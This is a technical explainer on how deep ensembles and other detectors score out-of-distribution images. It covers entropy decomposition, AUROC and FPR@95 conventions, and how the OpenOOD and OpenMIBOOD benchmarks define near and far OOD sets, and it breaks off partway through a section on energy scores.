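# Deep ensembles on near and far out-of-distribution detection benchmarks

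## How a deep ensemble scores an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes in a machine-learning model's training data. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, often five, trained separately on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Averaging the networks' predictions usually gives more accurate classifications than a single network does. It also yields measures of uncertainty, which researchers have used since 2016 to detect unfamiliar inputs.

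Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from image classifiers. Benchmarks sort the unfamiliar images into near-OOD datasets, which resemble the training classes or are hard to detect, and far-OOD datasets, which are clearly different or easy to detect. Published results support some readings of the common summary that ensembles do well on far-OOD inputs and poorly on near-OOD ones, and contradict others. The summary could refer to the raw detection score, the gain over a single network, or the ensemble's rank among rival detectors.

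### The detection task

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, with no option for "none of these". One trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that run from airplane to truck, will assign one of those ten classes even to a photograph of an apple. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the medical example of a model that recognises certain skin lesions but may, in a clinic, receive a picture of some other skin condition or of skin with no lesion.

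An OOD detector adds a second decision to the classifier's prediction. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite that runs about 40 detection methods under common conditions, writes that decision as a score and a threshold. The score S(x) is computed from the classifier's response to the input x, and a higher score means x is more likely to be OOD. If S(x) reaches the threshold λ, the detector flags x. Otherwise, it treats x as in-distribution (ID) and the classifier's answer stands. Much of the research on detectors is about what to use for S.

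An input is OOD in these benchmarks if its class is not one the classifier was trained on, whatever the image looks like. For an animal classifier with a dog class, a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID and a sharp photograph of a car is OOD. This matters for ensembles because a strange-looking image of a known class can also raise their uncertainty, and flagging it as OOD counts as an error.

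### Softmax and the simplest score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Here vₖ is the logit for class k. If three classes have logits of 4, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Increasing the top logit from 4 to 5 raises that class's probability to about 0.976 and cuts the combined probability of the other two by more than half.

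This formula makes the probabilities sum to one, so the known classes share all of the probability even when the input belongs to none of them. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 14, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. Any score computed from the probabilities therefore does not reflect the overall level of the logits, which some rival detectors, such as the energy score, use.

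The simplest OOD score is the largest of the predicted probabilities, and an input is flagged if this score is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a baseline for later methods. MSP can be badly misleading if taken at face value. When the paper tested a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) on random noise, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. MSP can still help detect such noise because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, and detection depends only on how the scores are ordered.

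Entropy is the other common summary of a set of probabilities, and the one on which most ensemble scores rest:

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K for K classes, when every class has an equal share. With two classes, entropy and MSP rank inputs identically. With more classes, their rankings can differ. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum probability, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040. In practice the difference may be small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which equals ln K minus the entropy, and their detection results correlated highly with those of MSP.

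### How researchers grade a detector

Researchers evaluate a detector by running it on ID test images and OOD images and measuring how well its scores separate the two sets. They usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image has a higher score than a randomly chosen ID image. Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Random scores would give about 50%.

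AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or changing the base of the logarithm doesn't affect it. MSP could therefore give 91% confidence on noise and still distinguish it from digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 90% for MNIST digits against that same noise and 85% against notMNIST, a set of letters in computer typefaces.

Those results are from 2016, on a small network and simple images. MSP has since become the usual baseline, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still describe it as the standard one in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. It scores lower on harder tests. For a network with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Zhang and colleagues measured MSP at 76.0% on near-OOD images and 85.2% on far-OOD images. Post-hoc detectors compute a score from an already trained classifier without retraining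 it, and the best one in their comparison reached 78.2% and 95.7%.

AUROC covers every threshold at once, and nobody can deploy every threshold at once. So most papers add FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Lower is better. Unfortunately "positive" does not mean the same thing in every paper. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, count ID inputs as positive. Zhang and colleagues, in version 1.5, count OOD inputs as positive. The label "FPR@95" then covers two different quantities:

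| Positive class | The threshold is where | FPR@95 is the share of |
|---|---|---|
| ID (OpenOOD v1) | 95% of ID inputs pass | OOD inputs that pass as well |
| OOD (OpenOOD v1.5) | the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs | ID inputs that it flags by mistake |

AUROC does not have this problem because its value is the same whichever class is treated as positive. Swapping the classes means reversing the sign of every score, and the chance that an OOD score exceeds an ID score equals the chance that the negated ID score exceeds the negated OOD score.

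The choice of positive class can change which detector looks better on FPR@95. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated several detectors, including two with an identical AUROC of 84.68%. With OOD as the positive class, the first had an FPR@95 of 61% and the second 46%, so the second looks clearly better. With ID as the positive class, FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs missed when 95% of ID inputs pass. By that definition, the first had 46% and the second 80%, so the first looks better. Because the score distributions were invented, the example doesn't show how often real detectors behave this way, but it does show that FPR@95 shouldn't be compared between papers without checking the definition.

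Checking a paper's convention also takes some care, because a paper can mix the two in the table. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats OOD samples as the positive class, as in the second row, but defines FPR@95 as the rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified, which is the threshold in the first row.

A threshold that depends only on ID data is more practical for someone running a detector, because they already have that data. Setting a threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of those inputs, which a benchmark can supply but a user often lacks. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object in particular to the habit of choosing a new threshold for each OOD dataset in an evaluation. They recommend setting one threshold, on ID data or on a separate validation set of OOD images, and keeping it for every test. AUROC doesn't help with choosing that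 threshold, because two detectors can both score 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other leaves hardly any.

### Training the members and averaging them

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, build a deep ensemble by training M networks independently, with M = 5 as the recommended default. Each network, or member, starts with its own random weights and processes the training examples in its own random order. Training uses a standard loss such as cross-entropy, which rewards putting a high probability on the correct class. The paper also includes an optional step, training on slightly perturbed copies of the inputs, but later work often omits it. For example, Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*,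 trained five copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, under standard settings with random seeds 1 to 5.

Networks with the same design and training data can still differ because a neural network's training loss has many low points, and different starting weights lead to different ones. Older ensemble methods created variety by giving each member its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and it made performance worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks generally do better with more data.

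At test time every member processes the input and outputs its own probabilities, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average:

q(k) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k)

where pₘ(k) is the probability that member m gives to class k. Averaging the logits and then applying softmax is a different operation, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the choice shifts the resulting confidence. Take two members, one with (0.99, 0.01) and the other with (0.4, 0.6). Averaging the probabilities gives the first class 0.695. Averaging the logits gives it 0.890, since the very confident member has a logit gap more than ten times as wide as the other's and carries the average with it. The entropy identity below holds for averaged probabilities only.

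Adding networks to an ensemble improves ordinary accuracy, with diminishing returns. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a top-1 error (the share of images where the highest-probability class was wrong) of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Training, storage and computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of networks, so five need about five times as much of each as one. This is a fair objection to ensembles when the alternative is a post-hoc score that needs one network and almost no extra work.

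The same paper has some of the earliest evidence on unfamiliar inputs. It tested ensembles trained on MNIST digits on notMNIST letters. Adding members raised the entropy of the averaged prediction on the letters, while entropy stayed low on the digits. Ensembles trained on house-number digits were also more uncertain on CIFAR-10 objects, and an ensemble trained only on the dog classes of ImageNet became more uncertain on non-dogs as it grew. Only the test of house-number digits against objects was plainly far-OOD. Yang and colleagues later listed notMNIST as near-OOD for MNIST, and the dog test also fits their description of near-OOD because both groups of images came from one collection. The paper reported these results as histograms without AUROC figures, so they show a gain from adding members but provide little evidence about rank.

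The gain also appeared in at least one recent large test. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet-50 networks with ImageNet as the ID data. On far-OOD images, a deep ensemble had a clearly higher AUROC than a single network, averaged over three runs.

### Splitting the ensemble's entropy in two

Ensemble entropy, H(q), is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities. It can be high because each member spreads its probability over many classes, or because the members confidently predict different classes. H(q) is exactly the sum of the members' average entropy and a term that measures their disagreement.

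The separation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ p(k) ln( p(k) / q(k) )

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Now take the divergence of each member from the average and find the mean over the members. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives two terms:

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖q) = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln pₘ(k) − (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln q(k)

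The first term on the right is the mean of the members' own entropies with a minus sign in front. In the second term, ln q(k) is the same for every member, so the sum over members can go first. That sum, (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k), is q(k) by definition, and what remains is −Σₖ q(k) ln q(k), the ensemble entropy. So

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖q) = H(q) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

or, in words, disagreement equals ensemble entropy minus average entropy. Put the other way round, ensemble entropy is average entropy plus disagreement. Since a KL divergence is never negative, averaging can leave the entropy where it was or raise it, but can't take it below the members' mean.

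Papers usually call this disagreement "mutual information". The name makes sense because, if we draw a member at random and then draw a class from that member's probabilities, disagreement is how much knowing the member would reveal about the class. If all members give the same probabilities, knowing the member reveals nothing. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of the KL divergences, while Xia and Bouganis use the mean. For a fixed number of members M, the sum is always M times the mean, so both rank inputs in the same order.

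Much of the literature interprets the two parts as two kinds of uncertainty. Average entropy represents "aleatoric" uncertainty, the noise or ambiguity in the data itself, and disagreement represents "epistemic" uncertainty, the lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Under this interpretation, disagreement should be the better OOD score, because an input from an unknown class is a clear case of missing knowledge. Gillis and Trappenberg, who trace the formal version of the split to papers from 2018, call it a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Their caution seems right, because the algebra above holds for any set of probability vectors, including those from badly trained networks, and does not explain why the members produced those vectors.

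### Three small cases

Two members and two classes are enough to show what each score registers. All the entropies here use natural logarithms.

| Member A | Member B | Average | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

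(The middle row looks off by 0.001 only because of rounding.)

When both members are evenly split, or are equally confident in opposite classes, the averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and ensemble entropy is 0.693, the maximum for two classes. Disagreement distinguishes the two cases, since it is zero for the evenly split pair and 0.495 for the contradictory pair.

Whether disagreement is a better score than ensemble entropy depends on how the members respond to ambiguous ID images and to OOD images. If an ambiguous ID image, such as a photograph that could be a cat or a small dog, leaves every member evenly split, while OOD images make the members predict different classes, then disagreement is the right score and ensemble entropy wrongly flags the ambiguous ID images. If OOD images also leave every member evenly split, disagreement gives them zero, the same score as the easiest ID image,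 while ensemble entropy would catch them. Deciding between these cases requires measurements on real networks, because the algebra is consistent with both.

The bottom row of the table shows a more serious problem. Both members put 0.95 on the same class, which is fine if the input belongs to that class. But if the input is OOD, the members share a confident mistake, and ensemble entropy, average entropy, disagreement and MSP all have the same values as they would for a clear ID image, so no threshold on any of them can separate the two. Adding members doesn't help if the new ones make the same mistake. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a mild version of this in 2016, when their digit-trained ensemble was tested on notMNIST letters and agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

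### Why diffuse members leave little room for disagreement

The identity also puts a ceiling on disagreement. No distribution over K classes has an entropy above ln K, so ensemble entropy can't exceed ln K, and therefore

disagreement ≤ ln K − average entropy

The members' disagreement can be at most ln K minus their average entropy, so the limit falls as their individual predictions become more diffuse. With two classes, ln K is 0.693. The contradictory pair in the table has an average entropy of 0.199, and its disagreement of 0.495 is at the limit. The evenly split pair has an average entropy of 0.693, so its disagreement must be zero.

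Disagreement can mislead because it is sometimes higher when two members predict the same class than when they predict opposite classes. If one member outputs (0.7, 0.3) and the other (0.3, 0.7), they predict opposite classes and the disagreement is 0.082. If one outputs (0.95, 0.05) and the other (0.6, 0.4), they predict the same class, but the disagreement is 0.097. A detector based on disagreement would therefore rank the second input as more suspicious. Ensemble entropy ranks the first input higher, at 0.693 against 0.533 for the second.

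Xia and Bouganis argue that something like this happens with real images, because members can disagree strongly only when their predictions are confident. In their experiments with five networks and 200 ImageNet classes, many OOD images produced high average entropy but low disagreement. They attribute the failure of disagreement to detect these images to the success of average entropy. Gillis and Trappenberg list the same weakness among the known criticisms of mutual information, which stays small when members give different but broad predictions.

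With many classes, though, the ln K ceiling cannot be the whole explanation. The number of members sets a second limit, ln M. The average q(k) includes member m's own share, so it is at least pₘ(k)/M, and the ratio inside the logarithm is at most M. Five members can therefore reach a disagreement of at most ln 5, or 1.61, however many classes there are. With 200 classes, ln K is 5.30, so the ln K ceiling is the tighter limit only when the average entropy exceeds 3.69, the entropy of an even spread over 40 classes. Below that point, overlap between the members' predictions can still greatly reduce disagreement, since two broad distributions may share most of their probability even when their top classes differ.

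Another measure of disagreement, the mean KL divergence between pairs of members, compares members with each other rather than with their average and has no upper limit. It is unstable because a single member that puts almost no probability on some class can dominate the score. A bounded variant based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this instability but is less sensitive. Gillis and Trappenberg compare the mathematical properties of these measures but do not name a best OOD detector among them, because they say the answer depends on the ensemble and the kind of shift.

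## What the benchmarks mean by near and far

To build an OOD benchmark, designers pair one ID dataset with several OOD datasets, sort these into near and far groups, and average a detector's AUROC within each group. So the claim that ensembles do poorly on near-OOD inputs is about the datasets that designers put in the near group, and they have used several rules to sort them.

### Sorting by content and sorting by difficulty

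For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sort the test datasets into near and far by what the pictures show. The near group is CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 other classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Like CIFAR-10, both show specific objects, such as bottles and apples. The far group is digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenery (Places365), which differ from the training photographs in subject and in low-level image statistics. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 in the near group, and the other datasets stay where they are.

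Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate near from far by the meaning of the labels on ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes are so varied. Instead, they sorted the datasets by how well detectors did on each. They classed the two harder datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO, as near-OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD.

SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 classes, all from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. The 980 classes were chosen by their distance from the known ones in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. NINCO is a smaller, hand-checked set. The iNaturalist set has 10,000 photographs of plants, and OpenImage-O has about 17,600 varied photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD.

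Yang and colleagues used a different rule in the first version of OpenOOD. They defined near-OOD datasets as those that differ from the ID data only in their classes (semantic shift), and far-OOD datasets as those that also look obviously different (covariate shift). The groups in both versions and in the medical suite OpenMIBOOD are as follows.

| Suite | ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
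| OpenOOD v1 | MNIST | notMNIST, FashionMNIST | Textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, Places365 |
| OpenOOD v1 | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | The other CIFAR set, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures, Places365 |
| OpenOOD v1 | ImageNet | Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O | Textures, MNIST, SVHN |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | The other CIFAR set, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
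| OpenOOD v1.5 | ImageNet, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| OpenMIBOOD | Cells in tumour slides (MIDOG) | Other tumour types, from people and dogs | Cervical cells (CCAgT), breast cells from needle samples (FNAC 2019) |
| OpenMIBOOD | Instruments in gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | Other instruments (Cholec80, EndoSeg15, EndoSeg18) | Bowel polyps (Kvasir-SEG), eye surgery (CATARACTS) |
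| OpenMIBOOD | Brain MRI, healthy or Alzheimer's (OASIS-3) | Strokes (ATLAS), tumours (BraTS), CT scans from OASIS-3 | MRI of the heart (MSD-H) and abdomen (CHAOS) |

FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, is near-OOD for a digit classifier and far-OOD for a CIFAR classifier because nearness depends on both datasets. With ImageNet as the ID dataset, however, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were near-OOD in 2022 and are far-OOD in version 1.5, even though the ID classes are the same. They were labelled near because they are natural photographs of unknown things, much like ImageNet's own, and are now labelled far because they are fairly easy to detect. A detector whose score on each dataset stayed the same would still get different near-OOD averages under the two versions, so those averages aren't comparable.

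Later papers often reuse the version 1.5 groups. *ClusterMine* (2025), which covers detection with models that match images to text, uses these groups and adds a newer dataset, ImageNet-OOD, to the near group.

Others have tried to measure nearness directly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, run each dataset through CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space. They compute four measures of distance from the ID images or class names and cluster the results into near, mid and far. SVHN is mid when either CIFAR dataset is the ID data and far when Tiny ImageNet is. With ImageNet as the ID data, they get only two groups. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) also uses CLIP similarity, sorting datasets into near, far and "farther" for models that locate objects in a picture. Measuring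 distance makes the grouping less subjective, but the classifier under test may represent the same images differently from CLIP.

### How much the sorting settles in advance

On ImageNet, near-OOD detection is harder partly by construction, because score gaps like the one between MSP's near-OOD and far-OOD results were used to define the groups. An ensemble's lower raw score on SSB-hard and NINCO than on iNaturalist would therefore be weak evidence of a weakness specific to ensembles. Its gain over a single network and its rank among detectors are more informative, because the grouping doesn't determine them.

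The CIFAR groups allow a fairer test of raw scores because they were sorted by content. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues found near-OOD slightly harder for MSP, which scored 88.0% on it and 90.7% on far-OOD. With CIFAR-100 the order reversed, and MSP scored 80.3% on near-OOD and 77.8% on far-OOD. The order also reversed for the energy score, which did about a point better on near-OOD, while several detectors that use features still did better on far-OOD. So digits and textures aren't reliably easier for a classifier to reject than photographs of unfamiliar objects.

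Difficulty also changes with the network. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a large network with much more pre-training than a standard ResNet-50, and reported the best detector for each dataset. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, 16.9% of NINCO images and 21.2% of Textures images were also accepted. NINCO, a near-OOD set, was therefore easier than Textures, a far-OOD set. SSB-hard was harder than both, at 33.1%.

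Some datasets are difficult because their makers selected difficult images. ImageNet-O, which was in the near group in 2022, consists of 2,000 ImageNet-21K images on which a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes was highly confident. This makes it poorly suited to comparisons involving a ResNet-50. The selection guarantees that this network's confidence will detect the images poorly, and a second network with somewhat different errors will tend to do better on them even if it is no better in general. Part of any gain on ImageNet-O from an ensemble of retrained ResNet-50s could come from this effect.

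Rozumnyi and colleagues built a dataset from images that people had mislabelled in ImageNet. They started with 2,597 images in the validation set that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators compared each image with the most similar classes and with the results of a reverse image search. They kept 655 images that show something they could identify outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray. Another 962 images showed one of the 1,000 classes, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

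The best detector on EVA02-L failed to flag 65.0% of these 655 images. With so few images, the 95% margin of error is almost four percentage points, which is small compared with the gap to NINCO. The images are hard to detect partly because people had already confused them with known classes. They also went through ImageNet's own collection process, so a detector can't identify them by a difference in source.

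### New classes in a new style

Most OOD datasets come from a different source than the ID data, and a detector can exploit the difference. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, note that iNaturalist and Textures cover very specific domains. They suspect that even NINCO and OpenImage-O contain hidden differences in style, because their makers departed from ImageNet's collection procedure. A far-OOD score may therefore measure how well a detector spots unusual-looking images as much as how well it spots unknown classes.

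To separate the two, they assembled 31,807 images from 637 ImageNet-21K classes, which share ImageNet's collection process. They removed every class above or below a known class in the WordNet tree, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class ice cream. They also dropped all organisms, whose categories overlap in ways the tree doesn't record, and spent about 20 hours removing classes that people can't tell apart in photographs, such as viola and violin. The remaining images represent close to pure semantic shift.

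For comparison, they used ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets by distance from the nearest ImageNet image, measured in the features of a separate network not trained on ImageNet. They computed AUROC for each subset with an ordinary ResNet-50. At similar distances, the newer detectors responded more strongly to known classes in a new style than to new classes in a familiar style. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but lowered the image's rank on two detectors by 38% and 40%, towards the OOD end.

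In 2023, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that newer detectors gained very little over MSP at recognising the new classes in their dataset across 13 network architectures. Rozumnyi and colleagues have since reported an AUROC of 96.2% on that dataset with EVA02-L and the best of their detectors. The older result still matters for reading far-OOD tables, because a detector that scores highest on Textures may be detecting differences in style rather than new classes.

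### Known classes among the OOD images

Many images in OOD datasets aren't OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the datasets commonly used with ImageNet and found that more than half of those from Places (59.5%), Species (57.0%) and SSB-easy (53.4%) show one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some overlaps are obvious from the labels, since Places has a hayfield class and ImageNet has hay. Others appear only in individual images, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

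| Dataset | Group in OpenOOD v1 | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Near | Not used | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | Not used | Near | 41.6% |
| Textures | Far | Far | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Near | Not used | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Near | Far | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | Near | Far | 2.5% |

(The rates apply to the datasets in common use. Yang and colleagues report filtering known classes out of their 2022 near group.)

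A detector that correctly accepts the zebra loses points for it, and better classifiers lose more. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a picture shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, recognised the oranges, which are a known class, and so accepted the image. This counted as a missed OOD input. A ResNet-50 missed the oranges and predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a successful detection. An ensemble is usually more accurate than one network, so it could lose points in the same way.

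Removing the contaminated images changes how detectors compare as well as their scores. On Species, using the same vision transformer, the share of supposed OOD images that passed as in-distribution fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. The difference is starker in *ClusterMine*, which compares six methods. MCM, which scores an image by its best match with a known class name, had the highest AUROC of the six on Places and the lowest on a hand-cleaned dataset.

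SSB-hard matters most here, because it supplies half of the near-OOD average for ImageNet in version 1.5. Suppose a share c of an OOD dataset shows known classes, and those images get the same scores as ordinary ID images. Against an ID image, each of them wins half the time. If the detector's AUROC on the genuine OOD images is A, the measured value is

measured AUROC = (1 − c) × A + c × 0.5

With c = 0.416, a perfect detector (A = 1) would score 79.2% on SSB-hard. Its near-OOD average would be 89.6% even if it scored 100% on NINCO.

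That is a worst case, and some detectors score higher. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured 92.7% on SSB-hard with EVA02-L. If the contamination rate is right, the formula implies that the images with known classes had higher OOD scores than ordinary ID images in at least 82% of pairs. So part of the 92.7% comes from flagging images that do contain a known class, though the known object may be small or in the background. EVA02-L had also been trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's classes, so those classes may not have been new to it.

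Contamination also makes it less certain that NINCO was easier than Textures for EVA02-L. If a quarter of the Textures images show known classes, many of the 21.2% accepted as in-distribution may have been classified correctly.

Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid this problem. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, more than half of which come from Species. The researchers checked every image by eye, using a classifier's top five guesses as reminders of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They discarded doubtful cases and any image with an object from those classes even partly in view. But they chose the NINCO classes to be challenging and varied, so the dataset is not a random sample of unknown things, and results vary widely around its average. For example, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as known,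 often classifying them as sea lions.

### Full-spectrum detection

The standard benchmarks use clean ID test images, so a detector that would flag a blurred photograph of a dog is not penalized. Zhang and colleagues include a second setting, full-spectrum detection, whose ID test set also includes images of known classes with a changed appearance. The detector must accept these while still rejecting new classes. The added images come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, ImageNet-R, which changes the style, and ImageNet-V2, which is a fresh sample of the same classes. The OOD datasets are unchanged.

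Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet when Zhang and colleagues made this change. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD. MOS, a training method that organises the classes into two levels, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. These drops in raw score don't show whether an ensemble keeps its gain over one network, though anything that raises uncertainty on blurred images of dogs will lower an ensemble's score here too.

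The argument for this setting is that flagging such images discards classifier answers that may be right. However, many are wrong, as the classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on the standard ID images and 54.4% on the full-spectrum ones. Under full-spectrum rules, a detector should accept a restyled image of a dog even if the classifier labels it a cat. Some researchers prefer that detectors flag any misclassified image, which makes the task failure detection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report that no modern detector beats MSP by that standard.

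Unlike full-spectrum detection, *OpenMIBOOD* scores altered ID images separately and treats detecting them as potentially useful. Hospitals often lack the data to train a classifier that works with every scanner, so a warning about an unfamiliar scanner is valuable. ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, separated standard brain scans from scans made with a different MRI setting or scanner, with an average AUROC of 98.8%. This is an excellent result in *OpenMIBOOD* but would be a serious fault under full-spectrum rules.

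### Near and far in medical images

The medical suite also broadens the definition of OOD to include inputs on which the classifier is expected to fail. In its brain benchmark, a classifier separates healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease using MRI scans. The near-OOD group includes CT scans from the same study, whose subjects fall into the same two classes. These scans are ID by class alone, but *OpenMIBOOD* counts them as near-OOD because an MRI classifier can't be expected to work on them.

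The three benchmarks differ in whether near-OOD is harder to detect than far-OOD. On the tumour slides, all 24 post-hoc methods had a higher AUROC on far-OOD than on near-OOD. On the surgical videos, 19 of the 24 did worse on far-OOD. MSP's AUROC on the videos was 50.2% on near-OOD, about chance, and 32.5% on far-OOD, which means it usually gave far-OOD images higher confidence scores than ID images.

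One of the two far-OOD datasets in the surgical benchmark, Kvasir-SEG, helps to explain the result. It has 1,000 pictures of bowel polyps, and *OpenMIBOOD* notes that only ten contain a surgical instrument. The classifier has a "No-Instrument" class, which it predicted for Kvasir-SEG images with more confidence than it had on its own ID data. That label is correct for 990 of the pictures, so the dataset is arguably not OOD for a classifier of instruments, even though it is far-OOD by anatomy.

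In the near group of the same benchmark, the classifier made a plainer mistake by being more confident on some OOD images than on ID images. When it predicted "Grasper", a gripping tool, its average confidence was 94% on robotic instruments from the EndoSeg18 dataset, which it had never seen, and 79% on ID images. The features of the EndoSeg18 images clustered close to the grasper class.

The tumour slides show how style affects detection within a single near-OOD group. One set of near-OOD cells came from the same scanner and institution as the training data and differed only in cell type. Another differed in cell type, species, scanner and institution. The best method in the suite, MDSEns, separated the second set almost perfectly but did much worse on the first. Despite its name, MDSEns is not a deep ensemble, because it measures Mahalanobis distance in several layers of one network. It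 also used OOD validation examples to set the weight of each layer. Both sets count equally as near-OOD, but only the first tests whether a detector can recognise a new class when the scanner stays the same.

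## What energy, Mahalanobis and feature-norm detectors measure

An ensemble's rank depends on the methods it is compared with. On these benchmarks, most of those methods are post-hoc detectors, which score an image from a single network's response. Their results therefore provide raw scores and ranks but don't show how much an ensemble gains from adding members.

The detectors differ mainly in which of the network's internal numbers they use. A classifier first turns the image into a vector of features, z, which has 2,048 entries in a ResNet-50. Its last layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of those features:

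vₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ

where wₖ holds the weights for class k and bₖ is a constant. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Each step loses some information about the image, which a detector can recover by working from the logits or the features.

### Energy and maximum logit

Suppose a three-class network outputs the logits (4, 4, 0) for one image and (1, 1, −3) for another. Every logit of the second image is 3 lower, so both images get the same probabilities, about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. MSP (0.495) and entropy (0.739) therefore can't separate them.

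The energy score can. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(vₖ)

If one image has logits (4, 4, 0) and a second has (1, 1, −3), their log-sum-exps are 4.70 and 1.70, so their energies are −4.70 and −1.70. Higher energy means more likely OOD, so the second image is scored as more likely to be OOD. Intuitively, an image with little evidence for any class produces low logits for all of them.

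The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit plus the energy. Familiar images tend to have a high largest logit and low energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

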